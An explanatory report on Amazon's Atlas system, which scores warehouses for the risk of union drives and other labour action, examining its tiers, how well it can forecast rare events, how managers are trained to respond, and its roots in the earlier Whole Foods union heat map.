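Atlas combines all its information about a warehouse into one number between 100 and 900, which Amazon calls the "Labor Continuity Score". A lower score means a higher risk. Fong likens a score of 100 to a "five-alarm labour revolt", while 900 means that very little is going on.

The score seems to express how likely a warehouse is to carry on as it is, without a union drive or a stoppage. A higher score would therefore mean a lower risk, just as the highest credit scores go to the borrowers least likely to default. Amazon's own name for the number is clearer than "risk score", the term used in several articles, which suggests that a high score means high risk.

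According to Breese, the score reflects the chance that workers will try to form a union, stage a sit-in or take other action that could reduce Amazon's productivity or profits. Because one score covers all of these, a warehouse where workers are about to walk out over the heat, with no interest in a union, could score about the same as a calmer one where they are quietly signing union cards. A manager would have to read the rest of the warehouse's entry in the spreadsheet to tell the difference.

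Rosenblum describes the calculation as a "point system" built with mathematical modelling, while Fong describes it as a forecast. In a simple point system, each measure adds or subtracts a set number of points, and the total is the score. A forecasting model instead uses past cases to estimate how likely an event is, and that estimate can be converted to a scale such as 100 to 900. Atlas could combine the two, as many credit scores do.

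Without the formula, it is safest to treat the scores as a ranking. Amazon considers a warehouse with a score of 250 riskier than one with a score of 500, but not necessarily twice as risky.

The only individual score that appears to have been reported is 223, for DJT6 in Riverside, California. Press found that this was the lowest score of any Tier 2 warehouse in the documents. Workers at DJT6 were complaining about stow and pick rates, which are how fast Amazon expects them to shelve goods and collect them for orders.

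### The five tiers

Amazon also sorts its warehouses into five tiers. The published accounts quote its wording for some of them and paraphrase the rest.

| Tier | Description | What puts a warehouse there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "future activity is imminent" | Workers are signing union cards, or a union is campaigning directly |
| 2 | "high risk" | A score between 200 and 300. Amazon expects these sites to reach Tier 1 eventually |
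| 3 | Labour activity is possible (Fong's paraphrase) | The forecast score, with no range reported |
| 4 | Lower risk (Fong's paraphrase) | The forecast score, with no range reported |
| 5 | "no immediate perceived risk" | A high score, with no range reported |

Amazon says only that it perceives no immediate risk at Tier 5 warehouses, the lowest-risk group, so it apparently thinks any site might organise some day.

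The phrase "future activity" in the Tier 1 wording is odd for a warehouse where workers are already signing cards. It makes more sense if it means the next step, such as an application for certification or a strike. Novara Media says Tier 1 denotes workplace disruption, but the definition Press quotes is based on card signing or a "direct 3rd party" (union) campaign, neither of which necessarily disrupts the workplace.

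A warehouse can enter Tier 1, the most serious class, before anyone has missed a shift. Like the severity grade for card signing, this definition supports the unions' view of why Amazon tells its leaders that higher scores are "better".

### Does the score decide the tier?

Breese writes that warehouses "appear to be categorised" by their Atlas score, and Rosenblum likewise describes the tiers as divisions of the scale. Fong gives a more specific account, in which the forecast moves warehouses into and out of Tiers 2 to 5, while Tier 1 is for sites with active card signing or campaigns.

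Fong's version is better supported. Press also worked from the documents and quotes a definition of Tier 1 based on events, whereas Breese expresses some doubt by writing "appear". Sagan's earlier report that Amazon watched for spikes in negative comments also fits Fong's version. Comments feed into the score, so a spike could push a warehouse down into Tier 2 before anyone there had signed a union card.

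BHM1, the warehouse in Bessemer, is further evidence that the tier depends on what is happening now. Amazon put it in Tier 2 in 2024, after both union votes there, so even two elections were evidently not enough to keep a warehouse in Tier 1.

The scale starts at 100 but Tier 2 starts at 200, so scores below 200 belong to none of the tiers set by the forecast. It is unclear whether such a score is enough to put a warehouse in Tier 1. Card signing counts as a high-severity event and may lower a warehouse's score so much that Tier 1 sites usually end up below 200. Alternatively, Amazon might move a warehouse into Tier 1 when its score falls below 200, even if managers know of no campaign. DJT6's score of 223 is consistent with both possibilities. A Tier 1 warehouse with a score of 350 would show that events can override the score, but no such case has been reported.

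The difference matters most for unusual warehouses. On Fong's account, a warehouse with high turnover, frequent injuries and hundreds of angry comments could go no higher than Tier 2 if nobody there had contacted a union. A warehouse where most people are fairly content would belong in Tier 1 if managers knew that a few workers were collecting signatures on union cards. If the score alone decided the tier, the first warehouse could easily be in Tier 1 and the second in a lower tier.

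Tier 1 is therefore closer to a list of the union campaigns Amazon knew about than to a list of its unhappiest warehouses. Amazon also may not have needed AI to put a warehouse in Tier 1, since a manager's report of card signing would have been enough.

### The warehouses in Tier 1

In 2024 Amazon had 16 warehouses in Tier 1, two in the UK (BHX4 and EMA4) and 14 in the United States and Canada. The North American sites include YVR2, LDJ5, SWF1 in Rock Tavern, New York, and DDT6 in Pontiac, Michigan. They also include two air hubs, KSBD in San Bernardino, California, and KCVG in northern Kentucky, which is Amazon's main one in North America.

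YVR2 clearly met the definition. Unifor applied in April 2024 to represent the workers there, withdrew the application six days later and filed again in May.

The case of EMA4 is less clear. Novara Media reports that Amazon recorded previous strike action there, which is neither card signing nor a current union campaign. Amazon may have known of a campaign at the site that the article does not mention, or it may apply the definition loosely enough to count a recent strike.

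At KSBD, Amazon recorded complaints about pay, management and safety culture, and listed "Internal Activists". More than a hundred workers there walked out in July 2024 over what the Teamsters called retaliation for union organising. The label might suggest that the workers were organising without a union, so either Amazon compiled the entry before it knew of the Teamsters' involvement, or it also uses the label for workers who organise from inside with a union's help.

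According to Rosenblum, only four of the 16 warehouses had a note in the spreadsheet that the threat was serious enough to justify sending in Amazon's rapid response team. Amazon must have used information besides the tier to choose those four, perhaps the scores or the judgement of its employee relations staff.

### What the complaints add

Amazon also listed workers' complaints for Tier 2 warehouses. At DIL3 in Chicago the complaints were about favouritism by managers, and at BHM1 they were about weekly shifts and attendance. Workers at SOR3 in Portland were unhappy about the women's restrooms. At SNJ1 in Woodland Park, New Jersey, they complained about noise and the music playlists.

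Some of these complaints are serious, but a playlist is unlikely to have made SNJ1 a high-risk site. The score more likely reflected other inputs, and the complaints column just shows what people there were talking about. Changing the music might remove the complaint without affecting the score much.

Complaints were also too common to single out a warehouse by themselves. Press reports that Amazon found comments on the Voice of the Associate board to be mostly negative in every region it tracked over three months. In 60 per cent of the North American regions, the most common subject was how process assistants treated other workers. In its summary, Amazon mentioned favouritism, disrespect and rudeness, which it said contributed to "a toxic workplace environment and overall low morale".

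If workers everywhere are complaining, a model that treated any negative comment as a sign of union risk would flag nearly every building.

The regional summary is also some of the best evidence for Amazon's account of why it collects this information. It criticises the company's own supervision and identifies a problem that better training of process assistants could reduce. An employer would want to know about that problem even if no union were interested in its warehouses.

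### The monthly trend

Besides the scores, the spreadsheets show how each warehouse is changing from month to month. LDJ5 was marked "Risk Increase" in a bright red box. Since a lower score means higher risk, its labour score had presumably fallen, though the accounts do not give the size of the drop that triggers this label. There is probably a similar label for falling risk.

The trend shows changes that the tiers do not. A warehouse could drop from 295 to 205 and stay in Tier 2, while another could enter Tier 2 by slipping from 305 to 295. The first has deteriorated far more, but someone looking only at the tiers would notice just the second.

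The trend is particularly useful for warehouses in Tier 1, which cannot move to a worse tier. The red box at LDJ5 also suggests that Amazon keeps scoring warehouses after a campaign has put them in Tier 1, since it would otherwise have little to compare from month to month.

Monthly figures can mislead. Indoor and outdoor temperatures are among the inputs, so a hot July might produce a "Risk Increase" even if no organiser had been near the building. The peak season before Christmas, when warehouses are busiest, could also raise the score by increasing injuries and complaints. Comparing July with the previous July, or adjusting for the season, would help, but it is not known whether Amazon does either.

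### Four entries from the spreadsheet

The entries for four Tier 1 warehouses give an idea of what Amazon's leaders saw. In the table, "not reported" means that journalists did not give the detail, though Amazon may have recorded it.

| Warehouse | Workers' complaints | Who was organising | Activity | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDJ5, Staten Island | Bathroom breaks, equipment, rest breaks, management, temperature | "Internal activists" | Organising | "Risk Increase" |
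| SWF1, Rock Tavern | Pay, time off in bad weather, equipment shortages | SWF1United and the Teamsters | Not reported | Not reported |
| DDT6, Pontiac | Safety, leadership | The Teamsters | "Card Solicitation Attempt" | Not reported |
| BHX4, Coventry | Not reported | Not reported, but the GMB was campaigning there | "active organising campaign" | Not reported |

All the complaints at LDJ5 concern conditions during a shift, not pay. Managers at the site could probably have dealt with several of them by changing break times or replacing equipment. The "Risk Increase" mark gave them a reason to hurry but didn't show why the risk had risen. The complaints might have grown, the activists might have become busier, or something might have happened at JFK8 across the street.

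The complaints in the SWF1 entry are unusually specific. Workers said they were short of "harnesses, scanners & batteries", which a manager could fix by ordering more. Of the four entries, this one best fits Amazon's explanation that Atlas shows where associates need more support. Yet it also names the groups organising at the warehouse, which a manager doesn't need to know to fix the shortages.

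SWF1United appears from its name to be a group formed by the warehouse's own workers. According to press reports, the workers had been petitioning and marching on management, and in 2023 they held a rally and a practice picket on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. It is unclear how much of this Amazon included in the spreadsheet.

**DDT6.** A "Card Solicitation Attempt" means that someone tried to get workers to sign union cards. It doesn't show how many signed, if any. If this attempt is why DDT6 was in Tier 1, a warehouse can reach the top class long before a union has enough support to win. But the Pontiac workers had also gone on strike in 2023 during Prime Week, Amazon's summer sale, so Amazon had other reasons to be concerned about the site.

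Managers could also log an attempt without asking anyone whether they had signed.

For **BHX4**, the Coventry warehouse, little is public beyond the tier and the words "active organising campaign". The accounts date the figures only to 2024, when the GMB narrowly lost its recognition ballot there in July. The entry may therefore describe a union heading into that vote. If Amazon compiled the figures afterwards, it evidently did not think the defeat had ended the campaign.

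The spreadsheet seems to mix set labels with free text. "Card Solicitation Attempt" and "Internal Activists", which Press quotes with capital letters, look like choices from a menu. The list of missing equipment at SWF1 looks more like something a person typed or software extracted from comments. If so, a manager or an employee relations specialist probably chose the labels, and the entries combine that person's judgement with the results of the text analysis.

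None of the reported entries names an individual worker, but whoever told Amazon about the "internal activists" at LDJ5 may well have known who they were.

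## Does Atlas predict union drives or record ones already under way?

Atlas does some of both. Amazon puts a warehouse in Tier 1 mainly because managers already know of card signing or a union campaign there, so that tier largely records drives already under way. Tier 2 looks like an attempt to predict new ones. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how well it works, because neither the published accounts of the documents nor Amazon's replies to reporters include an accuracy figure.

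Press reports use "predict" loosely for three activities that can go wrong in different ways. Detection means finding out that a drive exists, and a manager can check the result today by looking for the drive. Ranking by discontent means sorting warehouses by how unhappy their workers are now, and the ranking can be correct even if the unhappy workers never organise. Forecasting means estimating the chance that a drive will begin, and only later events can show whether the estimate was good.

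### Tier 1 and the campaigns Amazon knew about

Some of the Tier 1 campaigns were already in the open as 2024 began. Unifor's drive at YVR2 became public in the autumn of 2023, Press writes, and Amazon sent its rapid response team there in February 2024, two months before the union first applied for certification. At KCVG, the air hub in Kentucky, workers were regularly setting up union tables outside work. They describe their plans in Labor Notes' *Amazon Goes into Union-Busting Overdrive to Fight Campaign at KCVG Air Hub*, which also mentions meetings in grocery stores, churches and mosques, and donations from local unions of ironworkers and electricians.

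The two British entries also refer to a campaign already running at Coventry and an earlier strike at Sutton Coldfield. Sagan describes Tier 1 as the sites where union activity was "seemingly well underway".

Amazon labels the tier "future activity is imminent", which is a forecast of a kind, but an easy one, because a union that is collecting cards will probably go further soon. The list still helps a head office track campaigns in three countries, but that doesn't show that Atlas can foresee a campaign.

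### What Amazon claims for Tier 2

The claim that Atlas predicts union drives rests on Tier 2, the "high risk" warehouses that, according to Fong, Amazon expects to reach Tier 1 eventually. Sagan describes them more cautiously, as places with possible precursors of a union drive. On that description, Amazon might only be ranking warehouses by worker discontent and assuming that the unhappiest workers will organise.

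Some of Atlas's inputs, such as the local minimum wage, do not measure how workers at a site feel, which suggests that Amazon is trying to do more than record union drives already under way.

Amazon tells managers that Atlas lets them "look around corners". This is the most quoted phrase about foresight, but it is weaker than it sounds, because the rest of the sentence is about themes developing in workers' comments. Noticing that complaints about heat are growing is different from forecasting a union drive. The phrase "a prediction model for future organizing" is Rosenblum's, not Amazon's.

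Tier 2 also seems to have no deadline. Amazon forecasts that a Tier 2 warehouse will move into Tier 1, but the published accounts give neither a date nor a probability, so the forecasts can't be scored against outcomes the way daily rain forecasts can. If a Tier 2 warehouse stays quiet for three years, Amazon can still say that it will move up later. The company may use a fixed period internally, such as the next six months, and it would need one to test the model properly.

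Some successful forecasts could be detections of drives already under way. Unifor was organising at YVR2 for several months in 2023 before the drive became public. If Atlas had marked the warehouse as high risk that summer, the score would later have looked like a correct prediction, although the drive already existed and might have caused some of the complaints. No score for YVR2 from that period is public. An early warning is useful to Amazon either way, but the difference matters more to workers, because detection would mean that Amazon had picked up signs of organising before they chose to make it public.

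### Why rare events are hard to forecast

Union drives are rare, so even a good forecasting system will be wrong about most of the warehouses it flags. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 warehouses, 20 of which will see a union drive in the next year. Its system catches 80 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980. It therefore flags 16 warehouses correctly and 98 wrongly.

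| | Drive follows | No drive follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system flags 114 warehouses, of which 16, or 14 per cent, have drives. (The match with the 16 warehouses in Amazon's Tier 1 is a coincidence.) Most of the flags are wrong because a tenth of the quiet warehouses is far more than all the warehouses with drives. For more than half the flags to be right, the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about 1.6 per cent while still catching the same 16 drives.

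An overall accuracy figure would be misleading. This system is right about 898 of the 1,000 warehouses, so its makers could call it 90 per cent accurate, but a system that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate and useless. If Amazon ever publishes figures for Atlas, the most useful would be the share of flagged warehouses where a drive followed and the share of drives that the system missed.

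A company might still find the hypothetical system useful. A flagged warehouse has a 14 per cent chance of a drive, seven times the 2 per cent chance for a warehouse picked at random, and sending a specialist to 114 buildings is cheaper than sending one to 1,000. The false alarms would take up some staff time, and workers at the 98 warehouses flagged in error would get whatever extra attention a flag brings, though they had planned nothing.

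The rarity of union drives also makes a model harder to build. A forecasting model learns from past cases, and Amazon has had few drives compared with the "hundreds of data points" it feeds into Atlas. With so many measures and so few drives, some measures will match the past drives by chance, which can lead to what statisticians call overfitting. A model might learn, for instance, that drives happen where the indoor temperature is high and the average worker has been there for 14 months, and then fail at the next warehouse.

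Amazon could reduce the problem by training the model on more common events, such as walkouts and group complaints to management. That may be one reason why a single labour score covers every sort of labour action. Breese quotes Amazon's term for what Atlas is meant to anticipate, "disruptive labour events", and these surely outnumber applications for certification. But if Atlas correctly forecasts a walkout over the heat, that is little evidence that it can predict a union drive.

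### When managers act on a forecast

According to the documents, Amazon leaders can use the tiers to decide on staffing and "standard actions" at a warehouse. This makes the forecasts hard to test even with complete records. If Atlas flags a warehouse, managers respond, and no union drive follows, the records would look the same whether the response prevented a drive or none was coming.

Warehouses without union activity therefore do not prove that Atlas stops unions, as critics might argue, or that the money was well spent, as Amazon's staff might.

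In machine learning, a performative prediction is a forecast that changes what it forecasts. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues set out the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Ordinarily, a model is trained on past data and then applied to new cases of the same kind. The paper studies what happens when people act on the model's forecasts and so change the new cases. The model's owner can retrain it on the new data, but this changes the forecasts, and people's behaviour changes again. The paper proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the data shifts only a little in response to each change in the model. The stable model fits the data its own use produces. It is not necessarily the best model, because another might have produced data that was easier to forecast.

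A hypothetical case shows how this could affect Atlas. Complaints about heat have often come before union drives, so the model gives them a lot of weight. Managers at the flagged warehouses install fans, and the drives stop. In the next year's data, heat complaints no longer lead to drives, so a retrained model would give them little weight. Managers would then stop buying fans, and the drives might return. It is not known whether Amazon retrains Atlas or keeps track of how managers responded.

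Rating a warehouse as high risk can also affect what happens there. Managers who know about the rating will probably watch the warehouse more closely and record more employee relations events. Atlas uses those events in its scoring, so they could lower the score further and make the original rating seem justified even if workers had done nothing unusual. A clumsy response by managers could also push workers towards a union they had not been considering.

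At YVR2, Amazon's response to the union drive changed the outcome, though nothing shows that Atlas prompted that response. The labour board certified Unifor there in 2025 as a remedy for Amazon's surplus hiring and its campaign against the union. Anyone grading the Tier 1 list would count the certification as a success for Amazon's risk assessment, yet if Amazon had done less, the union could have lost the count and not been certified.

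The clearest way to separate false alarms from prevented drives is to flag warehouses as usual but leave a random half of the flagged ones alone. In the invented example, the company would leave 57 of the 114 alone, and about eight of those would have a drive. If only three of the other 57 did, the company's response might have prevented five, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The company would need several years of results, and it would have to accept some union drives that it thought it could have stopped. There is no sign that Amazon has tried this.

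### The 2024 lists and later events

The 2024 lists can be roughly compared with later events, although the comparison favours Tier 1 from the start. The certification at YVR2 came in July 2025. Coventry held its recognition ballot in July 2024, and more than a hundred workers walked out at the San Bernardino air hub the same month. But public accounts give only the year, 2024, for Amazon's figures, so the company may have compiled some of them after the ballot and the walkout. Organisers were active at all three sites in any case. The protests that Press describes at Rock Tavern and Pontiac took place in 2023, before the period the figures are dated to.

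Tier 2 is the better test. DJT6 in Riverside, which had the lowest score in the tier, has since had three walkouts, the latest on 2 September 2026. This is the best public evidence that a low labour score has predictive value, but it is only one warehouse, and a walkout is not necessarily a union drive. It is also unclear how many walkouts there were over the same two years at warehouses that Amazon considered safe. If they were common there too, the walkouts at DJT6 would be weak evidence.

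BHM1 in Bessemer is a poor test of whether Atlas can predict union drives, because after two union elections anyone who had followed the news would have called it a risk. It still has no union. Press mentions no later action at the newsletter's other three Tier 2 sites (Chicago, Portland and Woodland Park), but was not trying to trace what happened at each warehouse.

That makes one known case of later action among five warehouses. Even if Press had picked the five at random, which is unlikely, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent. Either an excellent model or one with no skill could have produced this result.

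A fair check would also look for drives that Atlas missed. In June 2026, the Teamsters (2026) announced that dozens of drivers at MCI9, an Amazon site in Liberty, Missouri, had joined the union. Press does not name MCI9 among the Tier 2 warehouses, but lists only some of them. Even if Atlas put MCI9 in a low tier in 2024, it may not have been meant to forecast two years ahead. The drivers may also have had grievances that the warehouse's survey answers and message board did not reflect.

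Anyone with the complete Tier 1 and Tier 2 lists could run a larger test. In December 2024 the Teamsters called a strike at many Amazon warehouses in the United States, according to a photo caption in Fong's article. A researcher could combine those sites with later petitions for union elections and compare how often a strike or petition followed at Tier 2 warehouses and at warehouses on neither list. The comparison would need to exclude sites where a campaign was already public, or it would again measure detection. It would also miss any drive that ended before workers went on strike or filed for a vote, and Amazon may have the only records of those.

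## What are managers told to do about a warehouse at risk?

Amazon gives its leaders a short list of uses for the scores. Most of the disclosed file is training for managers on how to talk to workers about unions, which is only loosely connected to that list. In the passages reporters have published, Amazon does not tell managers what to do at a particular score, and no public case shows a labour score leading to a specific action.

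### What the scores are for

Breese quotes Amazon as saying the tiers can "inform staffing decisions, resource planning, standard actions, and ownership to mitigate risks". "Ownership" is business jargon for responsibility for a task, so a high-risk warehouse would presumably get a person or team assigned to reduce the risk. "Standard actions" suggests a fixed set of steps, perhaps one set for each tier, but no such list is public.

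"Staffing decisions" is harder to interpret. It could mean sending more human resources specialists to a troubled warehouse, which would fit Amazon's explanation that Atlas shows where workers need support. It could also mean deciding how many warehouse workers to hire, and at YVR2 Amazon used hiring against the union. *Amazon Workers Win a Union as Company's Tactics Slammed* (Phan Nay, 2025) reports that 148 new employees started there between March and June 2024, and that the labour board found Amazon had hired 58 more people than planned.

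"Resource planning" also has a parallel at YVR2. Press quotes messages in which managers discussed sending 400,000 extra units through the warehouse, enough to get them fifty new hires. The quoted messages do not mention Atlas, and Amazon may not have had this tactic in mind when it wrote the appendix.

The risks are to what Amazon calls its "labour structure". This probably means the existing arrangement, in which the company deals with workers directly and not through a union. It could also mean having enough people at work to keep orders moving, since the labour score covers walkouts as well as union drives.

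### The rapid response team

Amazon's rapid response team consists of managers who travel to warehouses where workers are organising. Rosenblum calls them "union busters". Amazon says the team went to YVR2 to identify and deal with workplace concerns.

Amazon noted in the spreadsheet that the threat at four of its 16 Tier 1 warehouses was high enough to justify sending the team. The published accounts do not name the four, and the note does not prove that the team went. YVR2 is an obvious candidate because Amazon sent the team there in February 2024, but the spreadsheet's exact date is unknown, and Amazon may have compiled it after that visit.

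Most of what is known about the team's work comes from YVR2. Press writes that managers from elsewhere in Canada and the United States "pulsed" workers one to one, human resources jargon for quickly gauging their mood. Sahota, the board's vice-chair, found that the visiting managers were trying to learn how much support the union had and to get employees to talk about it. Managers also made "wellness checks" by phone on employees who were on leave, and brought up the union during the calls.

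The board found that the union campaign was a factor in Amazon's decision to send the team. The finding doesn't rule out Amazon's explanation, but a manager who only wanted to fix broken equipment would not need to know how many people supported Unifor.

### How managers are taught to listen

Sagan reports that Amazon trains managers to spot possible union activity. Most of the published warning signs are ones Amazon can track from head office, such as card signing and a rise in negative messages. Reporters have published far more of the advice on what managers should do after spotting them.

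Much of Amazon's guidance tells managers to be friendly, for example by learning workers' names, asking about their holidays and remembering things like a daughter's soccer game. It also tells them to give people chances to vent and to respond with "care and empathy". Fong says managers have a script for one-to-one conversations but "don't want to come across as scripted", and compares the sessions to the workshops in which unions teach organisers to win people over.

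Amazon also says managers should acknowledge a worker's feelings to reduce "the emotional person's resistance to logic". But Novara Media found advice on listening to concerns without "over-sympathising", presumably because a manager who agrees too strongly with a complaint, such as that breaks are too short, concedes part of the union's case.

Many companies that face no union drive give similar advice, and some workers would welcome a manager who followed it. Fong argues that the slides reveal the advice's real purpose, because they go straight from Amazon's ways of gathering feedback to union drives. The order of slides is weak evidence. A better clue is an instruction, reported by Press, for employee relations staff to work out whether a worker is willing to listen to "Amazon's philosophy and the facts about unions".

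### Informal leaders

Amazon asks its staff to look for "informal leaders", employees with influence over their co-workers. It tells managers to interact with them often, in the hope that they volunteer useful information. Amazon says these employees can also be "leveraged to share facts about the union" with their colleagues. It advises managers not to focus on people "who will never change their mind".

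To follow this advice, a manager has to judge individual workers. Amazon told Breese that it does not track individual employees' opinions, and that may be true of Atlas and any other company database. But someone on the warehouse floor still has to decide who is influential and who can't be persuaded. Even if Atlas flags a building without naming anyone, managers there could start sorting workers by their attitude to the union.

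Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser did not respond to Sagan's questions about these passages. He said the law protects employees who talk about the union among themselves and pass on facts. The law does protect them, but the training describes managers choosing which employees to encourage and what those employees should pass on.

### The talking points

Amazon sums up what managers may say in the acronym FORE, for facts, opinions, rules and experience. The main fact is that nothing a union promises is guaranteed. The main opinion is that Amazon values a direct working relationship with its employees. The training contrasts this with a union that would "speak for associates".

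Managers can also say that if the union succeeds, "associates will be required to pay dues", even those who never signed a card or voted for the union.

The warning about home visits is more open to question. Under the heading "Facts to Utilize", Amazon says a union could, for example, use the personal details on a membership card to "contact you while you are home or off work", and that people who do not work at Amazon might turn up at the door. Unifor's Justin Gniposky called this "fear mongering" and said that such visits were not part of Unifor's campaign. Some North American unions do visit workers at home, so the warning can be true of unions in general and still mislead workers about Unifor.

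Fong also lists things Amazon suggests workers could lose with a union, including overtime, transfers between warehouses, routes to promotion and the "open door" policy that lets them take problems directly to management. A manager would have to word these points carefully to avoid making a threat.

For "experience", managers can describe dealings that they or someone they know had with a union. Amazon adds, "Do not make up stories if you don't have one!!"

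The "rules" item tells managers not to change any work rules during a union drive. The likely reason is that workers or a labour board could see a sudden improvement as a bribe and a sudden tightening as a punishment, though Fong finds the item a confusing addition. The instruction also gives Amazon a reason to want early warnings from Atlas. If rest breaks are the problem, managers have more freedom to lengthen them while the warehouse is in Tier 2 than after card signing has put it in Tier 1.

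### Differences between provinces

Amazon tells managers that what they can say about unions depends on the province, and that employers in Alberta and Ontario can share their views more readily. It says managers in those two provinces are "expected to share the opinion" that unions are not the best option for its staff.

British Columbia restricts employers more, and Fong thinks it "near certain" that Amazon's training is more aggressive in places with weaker labour law. Press says more cautiously that management can be more aggressive where the law gives it more latitude. The contrast within Canada supports them, since Amazon evidently asks managers to do more where the law allows it. But the disclosed slides cover only Canada.

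### What managers must not do

The acronym TIPS, for threaten, interrogate, promise and spy, summarises what managers must not do. In Amazon's examples, a manager must not tell workers that they will be fired for mentioning a union, or offer someone a promotion to process assistant in return for the organisers' names. Press adds that Amazon repeatedly reminds managers that provincial law protects the right to organise.

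The advice on informal leaders is in tension with the ban on interrogation, because managers may not ask who is behind a union drive but can chat regularly with the person most likely to know.

These limits still count in Amazon's favour because they show that the company plainly told managers what not to do, but they do not show that managers obeyed. *Canadian Labor Department strongly criticizes Amazon.com*, a report by the German technology site heise, lists much of what the board objected to at YVR2, including daily meetings, closer supervision and working conditions that suddenly became less harsh. The table compares the instructions with the board's findings, as Doorey, Phan Nay and heise report them.

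| Amazon's instruction | YVR2 during the union drive |
|---|---|
| Do not threaten | Amazon implied that workers could lose existing benefits |
| Do not interrogate | Visiting managers tried to determine the level of union support |
| Do not promise | Amazon offered incentives |
| Do not spy | No finding reported |
| Do not change work rules | Working conditions suddenly became less harsh |

This does not show that managers at YVR2 ignored their training. The documents date from 2024, the year of the campaign, and Amazon may have written some of the slides after it, possibly because of what had happened in Delta. The senior managers who flew in and the supervisors who worked there may also have had different instructions.

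Some of the campaign followed the training closely. Amazon told workers on posters at YVR2 that "Unions charge dues" and that their wages after bargaining could be the same, higher or lower. It told the board that it was simply giving employees facts. Sahota replied that the company's conduct "cannot be considered in isolation" and found it intimidating and coercive as a whole. So a manager could keep to the approved talking points and still take part in a campaign that broke the law.

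### Practice at other Tier 1 warehouses

Accounts from Coventry and Kentucky resemble what happened at YVR2. The British magazine Big Issue reported that Amazon brought managers from other sites to Coventry and pushed workers to attend up to seven briefings, where managers spent about an hour telling them why they should vote against union recognition. Workers at an Amazon facility in Kentucky, apparently the KCVG air hub, told ABC News that the company had sent in employee relations officers, held mandatory meetings against the union and questioned active supporters one to one. Amazon spokesperson Eileen Hards said the company had disciplined workers there for breaking its policies.

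The Big Issue article is openly critical of Amazon, and the Kentucky account comes from workers involved in the dispute. No tribunal finding comparable to the one at YVR2 supports either. They still make it more likely that Amazon regularly brings in outside managers in response to a union drive, but neither mentions a labour score.

### Has a score ever led to an action?

The notes about the rapid response team at four warehouses come closest to an answer, because they connect Amazon's ranking of a site with something the company might do there. But they don't show whether the score, the tier or someone's judgement prompted them. Fong observes that the documents do not show how Amazon deploys employee relations staff in response to the risks it identifies.

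Amazon sent the team to YVR2, but the evidence from that warehouse doesn't include its Atlas score. The union drive there was already public, so the company could have made the same decision without Atlas.

Better evidence would be a dated score followed by a message that cites it as the reason for sending a team or changing a schedule. Amazon's managers put some of their reasoning in writing at YVR2. When a regional finance manager, Jeffrey Ho, asked the site leader, Sharath Nair, whether the warehouse needed more work routed to it, Nair answered, "I need volumes". Ho replied within ninety minutes, "we are working on driving volume". If managers discussed labour scores in the same way, Amazon may still have the messages.

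Unifor might have learned more if the board had let it question an Amazon witness about the training documents.

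## How does Atlas fit with Amazon's earlier conduct towards unions?

Atlas continues work Amazon had been doing for years. By early 2020, Whole Foods, the grocery chain Amazon owns, was scoring each store for the risk of a union, and Amazon's security analysts were rating sites in Europe for labour unrest. Atlas most resembles the Whole Foods system, but it covers warehouses in three countries and makes more use of what workers write. No published account identifies any of the earlier tools as Atlas's forerunner.

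Amazon's conduct in union contests is better documented than its tracking because labour officials have heard evidence from both sides about some of that conduct. They have found against the company at more than one warehouse. These findings make the unions' interpretation of Atlas easier to believe, but nobody has shown that Atlas or any earlier tool determined the outcome of any of these contests.

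### The 2018 training video

Amazon bought Whole Foods in 2017. In September 2018, a few weeks after reports that employees there were trying to organise, the technology site Gizmodo obtained a 45-minute training video that Amazon had sent to the chain's team leaders. *Amazon Sends ‘Anti-Union’ Training Video to Whole Foods Team Leaders* (Corbett, 2018) quotes the video's narrator as saying, "We are not anti-union, but we are not neutral either."

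Team leaders worked through scenarios where they had to spot "warning signs" of organising. Some signs were clear, such as petitions or union clothing. Others, such as workers loitering in a break room or complaining about wages, are common in workplaces where no union ever forms, so a team leader who took them seriously would have raised many false alarms.

Amazon told Fortune that the reporter had "cherry-picked soundbites", and that it was training managers to talk openly and directly with staff. Gizmodo kept the video private to protect its source, so outsiders can't judge whether the soundbites were chosen fairly.

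The approach in the video relied on what team leaders saw and heard. A complaint about wages in a Whole Foods break room counted only if a team leader overheard it. The same complaint on Amazon's message board can affect a warehouse's labour score even if no manager there has read it.

### The Whole Foods heat map

In April 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods was scoring all 510 of its stores on how likely employees were to form or join a union. The scores appeared on an interactive map of the United States, with red spots for high-risk stores. According to Slashdot's *Whole Foods Is Reportedly Using a Heat Map To Track Stores*, which quotes the report at length, the scores were based on more than two dozen measures. Whole Foods grouped them under "external risks", "store risks" and "team member sentiment".

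Several measures concerned unions directly. *Amazon-owned whole foods tracks employees with heat map tool*, a forum post that copies further passages from Business Insider, lists the distance to the nearest union, the size of local union membership, charges of labour-law violations and a "labor incident tracker". Whole Foods also treated higher sales, lower average pay and less racial diversity at a store as signs of greater risk.

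Reporters have not named race as an Atlas input, but they have named only a small part of the "hundreds of data points", so this is weak evidence that Atlas does not use race.

In a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*, Whole Foods said the map was "designed to identify stores at risk of unionisation", so that the company could send resources where they were most needed and deal with problems early. Whole Foods thus stated both of the purposes that people now argue over in the case of Atlas. It wanted to fix problems in its stores because this lowered the risk of a union.

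Whole Foods told Business Insider that an "overwhelming majority" of its employees preferred a direct relationship with the company, and that its open-door policy helped it respond to their needs. Amazon had not commented when Gizmodo's *Amazon’s Union-Busting Extends to Whole Foods Because of Course It Does* covered the story.

| | Whole Foods heat map (2020) | Atlas (2024 figures) |
|---|---|---|
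| Sites scored | 510 stores | Warehouses in the United States, Canada and the UK |
| Number of measures | More than two dozen | "Hundreds of data points" |
| Direction of the score | Higher means lower risk | Higher means lower risk |
| Workers' views | Internal surveys, calls to a human resources tipline | Daily survey questions, message-board posts, Reddit |
| Union activity | A log of incidents, distance to the nearest union | Events that managers record, union activity at nearby workplaces |
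| Result | Scores on a coloured map | A score, a tier and a monthly trend |

The message board text is probably the most important addition, because workers choose what to discuss there, whereas a survey covers only the questions the company thought to ask.

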